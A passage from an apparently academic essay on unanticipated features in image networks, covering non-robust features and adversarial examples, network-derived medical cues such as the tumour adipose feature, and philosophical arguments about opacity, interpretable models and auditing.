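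Nakkiran's results also depended a lot on the set-up. With a standard attack and his settings, the new network followed the invisible changes on 23.7% of pictures and the visible content on 40.4%. With another way of limiting the changes, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Networks can learn the invisible cues even when visible ones contradict them, but they don't always rely more on the invisible ones.

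Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a task that, he argued, contained no non-robust features. A network had to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 on his brightness scale, but the trained network failed after changes of 0.01 because fitting the wrong labels had distorted its decision boundary. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs like this one would not prevent them all.

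### Real patterns or artefacts

An argument from the philosophy of science suggests that non-robust features could be artefacts, regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. Much of the debate had considered only real patterns and noise. For example, a train's horn drops in pitch as the train passes a listener, although the horn itself doesn't change. Someone who understands the drop can use it to work out the train's speed, but someone who doesn't will draw the wrong conclusion about the horn. Non-robust features could likewise predict labels reliably and still reflect how networks process images more than what the images show.

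Sciences that can't check their instruments against a known truth often compare several different instruments. If a pattern appears with all of them, it is less likely to be an artefact of one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran what amounts to this check. They made one version of CIFAR-10 that kept only the robust features and another that kept only the non-robust ones, as extracted from networks trained on labels. They then trained networks on each version by four methods. One method used labels. The other three learned without them, by matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. A simple classifier on top of each network measured how much it had learned:

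relative usefulness = accuracy after training on one kind of feature / accuracy after training on the original pictures

The lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, although Ilyas and colleagues' results for non-robust features correspond to 0.823 when training uses labels. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and these transferred poorly too. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method and not "real" features.

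By the standard of comparing instruments, this is good evidence that much of what non-robust features capture depends on the training method. The features are still useful, though. If a network trained on ordinary pictures scored 80%, a relative usefulness of 0.307 would mean a score of about 25%, well above chance on ten classes. A pattern can also be real even though most observers miss it. Many birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people.

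### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and got similar results (62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule). They then estimated how often a standard attack uses features and how often it uses what they call "adversarial bugs". For each altered picture, they measured how much the alteration changed the average output of four more networks of the same design. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as swapping in a real picture of the wrong class. A score near 0 indicates a bug that affects only the attacked network.

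| Largest change allowed to each brightness value | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

So the weakest attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones nearly always change something that other networks also use. The bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped or slightly rotated pictures that Nakkiran's method had altered, 85.7% went back to their correct class, whereas 95.1% of pictures from a standard attack kept the wrong label. But the four comparison networks shared the attacked network's design and training method, so we can't tell from a high score whether a pattern exists in the world or is an artefact of that method, and the doubt that Li and colleagues raised remains.

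In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples at least partly because of superposition, in which a network represents features as overlapping directions. In their account, small changes to the image can interfere with a feature through the directions it overlaps. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed the robustness, and vice versa. In real networks, they could show only that making a network more robust reduced its superposition, because nobody could adjust superposition directly.

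*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this result to the one by Ilyas and colleagues by treating non-robust features and superposition as parts of one explanation. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures with their correct labels, leads the network to drop non-robust features. It then has fewer features to store, so they overlap less. In synthetic data where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

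Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples that does not depend on useful features. They considered all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including images no camera would produce, and estimated in how many independent ways those images vary. For a standard network the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with around 10 to 20 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class. The network's "cat" region therefore spreads through nearly all of image space and includes pictures that look like pure noise. Any photograph of a dog is close to some part of that region, so a small change is enough to make the network classify it as a cat. The images that CLIP matched to a caption of random letters varied in about as many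 ways as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks and found, as predicted, that the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions. The geometry explains why a wrong class is always nearby. By itself, it doesn't explain why a new network can learn to recognize real deer by training on images of cats altered so that another network classifies them as deer, so it complements the account of Ilyas and colleagues more than it replaces it.

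Non-robust features can also mislead a network when nobody has attacked it. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained (robust) one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the robust one was right on 2,140. They attribute the second group to fine-grained cues that point to the wrong class. After they filtered out fine detail, the standard network got up to 31.8% of that group right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group contained only pictures the standard network had got wrong, so its score could only rise from zero. In a more informative test, they transplanted the fine detail from these pictures into others, and the wrong answer carried over only 0.17% of the time. The misleading effect depends on how the detail fits the rest of the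 picture.

By late 2026, the evidence partly supports both sides of the original argument. Standard networks use cues that people can't see and that predict labels on new pictures, but some adversarial examples don't involve such cues. It is still unclear how many of the cues are artefacts of the training method.

### Invisible cues in medical images

In medicine, an invisible cue could be a sign of disease that doctors have missed, or a quirk of the data that won't hold at another hospital. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on the altered images reached 59.2% accuracy at classifying nine types of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% at detecting pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues assigned the wrong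 labels at random, so the leakage that Goh found could account for part of these results.

They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, first on clean test images and then on the same images with blur, noise, altered contrast or similar damage.

| Task and test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue types, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
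| Tissue types, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

If adversarial training mainly removes non-robust features, those features improved performance by 10 to 12 points on clean images in these two tasks and reduced it by far more on damaged ones. The damage was artificial and the images were only 32 pixels wide, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a clinic. A hospital would still want to know whether its network outperforms its doctors by using cues that disappear when someone adjusts the scanner.

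### A patient's sex from the retina

Some cues that specialists have overlooked are visible. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that such photographs reveal a patient's sex. There are easier ways to find out a patient's sex, but it makes a good test case because the right answer is on record.

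Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps of the regions that influenced the network. For predictions of sex, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula (the area of sharpest vision). They did not show which features of those regions the network used. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Edward Korot and colleagues (2021) found that a similar network predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. Disease there may hide a cue, although diseased eyes could also differ in other ways.

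In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize sex from retinal images, studied heatmaps of its decisions, and wrote down 14 measurable ways male and female retinas might differ. Nine of these held up on a separate set of images, and five of the nine held up again on another. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

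The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards they did significantly better, with an effect size of 2.63, meaning the average gain was 2.63 times a standard deviation in scores. An effect size can be that large even when accuracy is modest, if the ophthalmologists' scores were close together, so it does not mean they matched the network.

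Testing the guesses on new images was important because people can read almost anything into a heatmap. The tests established that the sexes differ in these five ways, but they didn't show that the network relies on those differences. To check that, someone would have to alter the vessels or the brightness around the disc and see whether the network's prediction changed. The ophthalmologists learned to see differences that researchers found through the network, and these may be only part of what the network uses.

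### Tumour cells next to fat

In cancer pathology, people have learned a feature that came more directly from a network. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 cases to predict how long patients would survive. Its risk scores added information to what doctors already record, such as tumour stage and grade. Those clinical measures explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores.

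To find out what explained the rest, the researchers cut the slides into small patches and used a second network, built to judge how similar images are, to sort the patches into clusters. The amounts of each cluster in a case explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the risk scores. Pathologists could then compare the patches in a cluster side by side. The cluster most strongly linked to high risk showed clumps of poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost the look of normal tissue) right next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour adipose feature. People asked to identify this feature in patches were right 87.0% to 95.5% of the time.

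Recognizing a patch is easier than judging a whole slide and predicting a patient's outcome from it. Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues (2023) studied the harder task in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Pathologists examined slides from 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer and rated the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread. They found it in 120 patients, and it was widespread in 63.

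When the question was whether the feature was widespread, two pathologists agreed in 90% of cases. Since it was not widespread in most patients, they would often have agreed by luck. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here κ was 0.69, so chance alone would have produced agreement in about 68% of cases. By the usual conventions, a κ of 0.69 is substantial agreement, though far from perfect.

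The ratings also predicted survival. Among patients with cancer of the same stage, those with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). Where the feature was widespread, the ratio was 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85). The finding needs repeating elsewhere, because the evidence comes from past records at one Italian centre and the lower end of the first interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect. The study does show that people can learn a feature from a network and then use it without the network. No designer specified the feature, but pathologists already knew its components. They graded tumour cells by how abnormal they looked and recorded whether a tumour had grown into the surrounding fat.

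Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) did a similar study in chess, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, using AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its internal activations, kept those that another network could learn from examples, and showed positions illustrating them to four grandmasters. All four then solved new positions based on the concepts better than before.

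### What people can learn

Pathologists could learn the tumour adipose feature because it is visible at ordinary magnification and researchers could isolate it and show many examples from different patients, all with the same recognizable content. The retinal differences are also visible, but the two groups overlap and differ only in degree, so a doctor has to know which quantities to compare. In both cases, people could check what they had learned against the patient's survival or recorded sex, which didn't come from the network.

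Non-robust features lack at least the first of these advantages. Making them stronger might not help, since Li and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues both report that they look like noise even in isolation. If they depend on the rest of the picture, as the fine detail that Zhang and colleagues transplanted seems to, a teacher also couldn't collect clean examples of one for a student to study. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that networks trained in another way may not use the same features, so a student might be learning features specific to one training method.

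People can sometimes tell how an adversarial image will fool a network. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given to such an image, and they did well above chance. But many of the images were visibly odd patterns, and guessing a network's label for an odd pattern is a different task from seeing an imperceptible change in a photograph. None of the studies of non-robust features described here tried to train people to see them, so people might still be able to learn to see some of them.

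The successes are also weak evidence of how many features people could learn. Wulczyn and colleagues singled out a cluster with a distinctive appearance, and Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that their student network couldn't learn. To make a fair estimate, researchers would need to draw features at random from those a network relies on, try to teach people each one, and count the failures.

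## Do unanticipated features make the opacity objection stronger?

The engineer of 2012 complained that nobody could say what a network's middle layers measured. A critic who knew about the stranger features that researchers have found since then could turn the complaint into an argument with two premises:

- Audience premise: to explain a decision to someone, an explainer must use terms that the person has.
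- Feature premise: some networks decide by features that those terms do not express.
- Conclusion: nobody can explain some of those networks' decisions to that person.

The conclusion follows only if "terms that the person has" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true.

### Terms people have and terms they can learn

If the phrase means words the person already knows, the feature premise is easy to support, since nobody had a term for high-low frequency detectors until researchers coined one. But the audience premise is false, because people often explain things with new terms. Most readers can follow a description of an "Elsewhere" feature the first time they read it, and people learned to recognize the tumour adipose feature in patches of slides.

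If the phrase instead covers any term the person could learn, the audience premise becomes plausible, but the feature premise requires features that people cannot learn. Non-robust features are the best candidates. Whether they are artefacts of a training method matters little here, because a network's decision can depend on an artefact and be just as hard to explain. None of the studies of these features tried to teach people to see them, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. On this reading, the argument probably holds for some decisions, such as those that an attacker flips with an invisible change, but nobody knows how many ordinary decisions it covers.

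What people can learn in practice depends on their time and training. A pathologist knows what poorly differentiated tumour cells look like, while a patient with ten minutes in a consulting room probably doesn't. A doctor might be able to explain a decision to the pathologist but not to the patient, so an argument about "people" in general leaves out this difference.

The feature premise also includes the claim that networks use these features to make decisions. To establish this, someone has to change the feature and see the decision change, because finding a nameless direction doesn't show that the network uses it.

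The word "explain" is also ambiguous. An auditor who asks for an explanation may want to understand a feature, account for a single decision, or certify that nobody has missed anything important. Even a perfect understanding of one feature may not explain a decision, because that feature may be one of thousands that contributed to it. And an auditor who has explained every decision so far may still have missed the feature that will cause the next failure.

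### What kind of opacity is it?

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that every weight in a neural network is available for inspection. In that sense the network is transparent, but people usually lack an interpretation of the weights in terms of what the network is about.

Duede borrows three terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. A model is tractable if a computer can run it. It is intelligible if someone could in principle work out what its parts mean and how they relate, and fathomable if a person can see straight away how it gets from its features to its output. By these definitions, a weighted sum of 3,780 HOG measurements is intelligible but hardly fathomable. Unanticipated features threaten intelligibility as well as fathomability.

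Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes transparency of an algorithm, of its realization in code, and of the way the code runs on particular hardware and data. Duede applies this distinction to neural networks and concludes that nobody can know which algorithm a network uses, because the network develops it during training. High-low frequency detectors count against that inference, because they also developed during training and researchers still worked out most of their algorithm from the weights. If nobody designed an algorithm, nobody knows it at first, but researchers may discover it later. So far they have done this only for small groups of neurons, not for a whole vision network.

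According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even full access to the learning process does not make it comprehensible. The complaint about unanticipated features concerns what a network has learned, and researchers can make progress on it without understanding training. For example, they explained what high-low frequency detectors compute without tracing how the weights got their values.

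Duede argues that opacity is a serious problem when a network's output has to justify a claim or a decision, but much less of one when the output only suggests where to look. In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so there probably was a connection. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input, which narrowed the search to three quantities, and used these to formulate a conjecture. A mathematician can judge a proof of such a conjecture without knowing anything about the network.

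Pathologists can check the tumour adipose feature against survival, so it likewise no longer depends on the network. An unanticipated feature can be very valuable to someone looking for new signs of disease. It is more of a problem in a network that grades slides by itself, because a doctor has to act on the output without such a check.

### Inscrutable, nonintuitive or just unexpected

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that critics of machine learning often treat two problems as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them in practice. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't sensibly explain why they work. The first problem requires a usable description of the rules, and the second requires an account of why the rules are what they are.

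In a footnote, Selbst and Barocas distinguish "nonintuitive" from "unintuitive". They use "unintuitive" for a result that people would not expect but easily understand once someone explains it. In another footnote, they mention that an image network might create features with no equivalent in human thought. They count these features under inscrutability and say little more about them, because systems for decisions such as credit mostly use features that experts wrote by hand.

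The table sorts some features found in vision research by these definitions. Where the borderline cases fall depends on how good an explanation one expects.

| Feature | Can people say what it is? | Can they say why it helps? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-low frequency detector | Yes | Yes, it helps to find boundaries | Unintuitive |
| "Elsewhere" feature | Yes | They have an untested guess | Unintuitive |
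| Tumour cells next to fat | Yes | Partly | Unintuitive or nonintuitive |
| Longer blood vessels in men's retinas | Yes | Not obviously | Nonintuitive |
| Non-robust feature | No | Only that it predicts the label | Inscrutable |

Many features that surprised researchers are only unintuitive, and publishing a description of them largely solves that problem. Non-robust features are the clearest example of the kind that Selbst and Barocas set aside.

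Familiar features can be misleading too, because people are quick to make up explanations for them. Selbst and Barocas discuss an experiment in which a network distinguished wolves from huskies mainly by whether there was snow in the background. They think the example is persuasive because everyone recognizes snow, knows that it isn't part of a wolf, and can imagine why photographs of wolves would contain it. While writing about it, however, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up; the opposite explanation would have sounded just as plausible.

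An engineer who mistakes an "Elsewhere" feature for a grass detector also has a ready explanation, whereas a strange pattern might have made him suspicious. When people can't judge a relationship by intuition, Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how developers built the model, including which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that unfamiliar concepts are central to the difficulty of understanding AI. They picture machine concepts and human concepts as two overlapping sets, with some machine concepts outside the human set. They expect careful inspection to reveal differences even where the sets seem to overlap. They propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach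 machines.

Their paper explicitly assumes that human and machine concepts differ, so it can't serve as independent evidence that they do. One of their examples is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suspect that this move, which surprised experts, came from a general idea that people still don't understand. Another example is the chess study in which grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero. That study supports both sides, since the concepts were new to the grandmasters but they still learned them.

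Hewitt and colleagues' warning about familiar words has better support. In 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, whose activation was a fairly good indicator of whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call the concept "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. CLIP's "piggy bank" neuron shows why such a reminder would be useful, since it also responds to dollar signs. However, the researchers who noticed this were able to describe it in ordinary words.

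To test the proposal, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. For each new word, they trained the list of numbers that represents it and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained on prompts containing the word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one.

Two of the words stood for human concepts. When the researchers asked Gemma for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, it never met the limits, but it did so much more often when their new word replaced "ensure" in the request. The other word was for diversity. Asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma mostly said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target. That is close to the 2/9, or 22%, that a model would reach if it never guessed anything else. Random guessing does far better in only ten attempts:

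1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69%

With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

The third word stood for a machine concept, response quality as Gemma scores it. The researchers had Gemma score several of its responses to each prompt and trained the word on the best and worst of them. Gemma's average score was then 3.8 when they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones.

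These results show that a new word can control a model, but they are much weaker evidence that people need new words to understand one. The words for length and diversity carried concepts from people to the machine, while the opacity objection concerns concepts that would have to pass from the machine to people. The word for "good" goes in that direction, but the researchers had chosen the concept themselves, and the experiment did not test whether people learned it. They could also describe in plain English what they noticed about Gemma's scoring, which favored effusive, richly worded answers and often ranked refusals lowest. The experiments used only text, so they don't show whether a new word would help anyone understand a feature of images.

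### Are existing words and methods enough?

Hewitt and colleagues respond to the view that people already have all the words they need, because a longer description can always stand in for a missing word. They accept that such a description may be possible but call it cumbersome. They say that without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time and couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but on this account a missing word is more an inconvenience than a barrier to understanding. Researchers had already seen what high-low frequency detectors do when they named them, and they made the name from existing words.

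In experiments by Colin and colleagues, people could locate some features that they could not describe accurately, so the opposing view's claim that people can't understand what they can't describe is too strong.

Another view is that a complete map of a network's features and circuits would explain everything it does. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps can keep up with larger models. They also point to the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system scientists have mapped completely without reaching a meaningful understanding of it. In addition, two runs of dictionary learning on the same network can produce rather different maps.

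Hewitt and colleagues argue against the related view that an ideal account would describe the mechanism with as little simplification as possible. They say that there is no obvious level of detail at which to stop, and that nobody would want an account at the level of atoms.

This reply doesn't count against the work on high-low frequency detectors, which simplified each detector's weights to two factors. The researchers had the opacity objection partly in mind. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises the worry that this way of studying networks might work only for highly intuitive features, and answers that people can understand "at least somewhat unintuitive features" by finding comprehensible parts. One good example refutes the claim that surprising features are beyond understanding.

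It doesn't show how often the method will work, though. The detectors have only a few layers below them and respond to an obvious visual pattern. They are also near-copies of one another, so researchers could compare fifteen versions of one circuit. A feature near the top of a network may depend on hundreds of parts that nobody has described. Even in mixed3b, one layer above the detectors, many neurons have no simple description.

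### Will machine concepts converge with ours?

Hewitt and colleagues also argue against the view that the gap will close as models get larger and better. They expect people to remain unable to reason about adversarial examples. They also think machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap, since by definition people don't yet know how to do what those machines can do.

Superhuman performance alone doesn't show whether a system's concepts are strange, because a system can outperform people by being faster, having a better memory or making fewer slips. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but uses no concept that a schoolchild lacks.

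Whether networks learn the same features as each other is a separate question from whether they learn the same features as people. Barez and colleagues list universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features, among the core hypotheses of their field. High-low frequency detectors are good evidence for it in early layers, because they appear at similar depths in four networks with different designs. Universality would help auditors, who could reuse one description of a feature for many systems.

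Several networks can rely on the same cue even when people can't see it, as may happen when one adversarial example fools several of them. Sharing the cue makes the problem more widespread without making it easier to understand. Networks also diverge when their training differs, as CLIP and DINOv2 did over Brazil.

There is little evidence that size alone makes vision networks' concepts more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people were no better at predicting the responses of units in larger networks than in smaller ones. Colin and colleagues found a larger label-trained transformer easier to understand than a smaller one, but this was only one pair of models. Adversarial training looks more promising, because it leads networks to drop some of the cues people can't see. If networks' concepts do converge with people's, it may be because people chose a training method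 that favours visible features.

### One decision and 3,780 reasons

A fair test of the opacity objection also has to consider how well the decisions of hand-designed systems can be explained. Selbst and Barocas list four properties that make a model easier to follow: linearity, monotonicity (an increase in an input always pushes the output the same way), continuity, and a small number of dimensions. The last step of a HOG detector, which adds up weighted measurements to get a score, does well on the first three but has 3,780 dimensions.

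Suppose such a detector mistakes a lamp-post for a pedestrian. In an invented example, 1,900 of the measurements add 31.0 to the score and the others subtract 30.6. The total is 0.4, and the detector reports a person because the score is above zero. If the ten largest positive contributions are 0.06 each, they make up about 2% of the 31.0. Removing them would reverse the result, but so would removing thirty positive contributions of average size, and there are an enormous number of ways to choose thirty.

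No single one of these groups is the reason for the mistake. Selbst and Barocas make the general point that when many features each contribute a little, a full list of reasons is unhelpful and any shorter list is arbitrary. So even the engineer has no useful explanation of the decision.

A system with learned features can do better on this demand. The last step of Goh and colleagues' ImageNet classifier uses only about three neurons per class, so a person can read it in full. Its accuracy was modest, and each neuron's output still comes from a complicated computation. But the classifier shows that the number of features behind a decision can matter as much as whether a person designed them.

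### Building models that explain themselves

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build models they can follow from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. Many explanations of a black box come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and users may not know when.

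Heatmaps have a different weakness, which is that they can show which part of a picture mattered but not how the network used it. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmap of the evidence that a photograph showed a Siberian husky looked much the same as the one for a transverse flute in the same photograph.

For images, Rudin's alternative is a network with a "prototype layer". During training, this layer picks out parts of the training photographs that are typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network then classifies a new bird by comparing its parts with the prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities. This sum is a faithful explanation of the last step because it is the actual computation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

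Prototypes don't need names, so they suit features that people can recognize but not put into words. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, and it measures similarity with ordinary learned layers. A bird's head might match a prototype because of its beak or because of a faint pattern that nobody can see. The last step is readable, but the similarity score may still depend on unanticipated features.

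Rudin also answers people who value black boxes for finding hidden patterns. She says that if a pattern is important enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it as well. Her argument relies on what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that predict about as well as the best one. When many different models can predict well from the data, this set is large and probably includes a simple one.

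The argument is convincing when the data are a table of meaningful quantities. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, but on data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate.

COMPAS is also a warning about hand-designed systems. Experts designed it without standard machine learning methods, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Its length is a weakness as well. If typists make mistakes in 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with 130 entries is

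1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73%

The Rashomon argument is less convincing for features that people can't see, because a model limited to visible features can't use them. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, accept that an interpretable model may sometimes be less accurate, but argue that facing this openly is better than relying on explanations added afterwards.

Mouton and colleagues' tests of medical networks suggest that how discouraging invisible cues affects accuracy depends on the images. Adversarial training, which discourages such cues without making a network interpretable in Rudin's sense, lowered accuracy on clean images and raised it on damaged ones. A hospital would therefore need to know how clean its images are before it could tell whether it would lose accuracy. One of Rudin's policy proposals would help by requiring organizations that introduce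 a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

### Finding what nobody listed

Certifying that nothing important has escaped notice is the hardest of the three demands, and even features with simple names can be missed. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. An auditor working from a list of medical signs would have missed this feature, even though everyone involved could read the word.

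Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for this kind of search. The group includes all three researchers behind the theory of atomic features. They divide tasks into those that act on a known concept and those that look for an unknown one. Sparse autoencoders have done badly on the first kind. In 113 tests of whether a text had a given property, for example, classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly.

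The results are better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In one study, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on news headlines to find out what makes people click on them. They selected the features that predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the other methods they tried, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

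Once a feature has a description, researchers can also label the headlines directly for that concept and check whether the concept predicts clicks. This check doesn't need the dictionary, so it matters less if the feature was unreliable.

A footnote limits what this shows about opacity. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean a concept that the researcher could not have specified in advance, even though it may be familiar once found. Their example is surprise, which everyone understands but which a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks. The safeguard depends on this familiarity, since someone has to recognize the concept to label new examples. If nobody could recognize a feature, there would be no labels to check.

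*Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a similar order for images. Its method finds features in CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, names them from a large vocabulary, and trains an interpretable classifier on them. The search doesn't start from a list of concepts, but the names come from a fixed vocabulary, so the method shares the weakness of others that name features this way.

Discovery can show that something is present, but it is much harder to show that nothing else is. Suppose an auditor draws 300 features at random from a dictionary of 32,000 and finds none that are harmful. If 1% of the features were harmful, the chance of this result would be

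0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can rule out that much more than 1% of the features are harmful, but 1% of 32,000 is still 320 features. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every harmful feature and that the dictionary contains all the features the network uses. The second assumption is unsafe because dictionaries from different runs differ too much.

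Hand-designed systems have an advantage here because their list of features is complete. A HOG detector has 3,780 measurements, and nobody will discover another one. But the list doesn't show everything the system responds to. A weighted sum of edges can respond to lamp-posts, or to printed letters whose strokes happen to fit the weights. Selbst and Barocas similarly point out that neutral-looking rules may still put one group at a disadvantage, and that reading the rules often isn't enough to find out. Anyone certifying a HOG detector would therefore also have to test it on many kinds of images.

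An auditor of a learned system has to work out what to test for without a complete list of its features. Barez and colleagues observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. This matters a great deal for certification, because an auditor can overlook even a familiar feature if nobody specified it. It matters little for understanding such a feature once it has been found.
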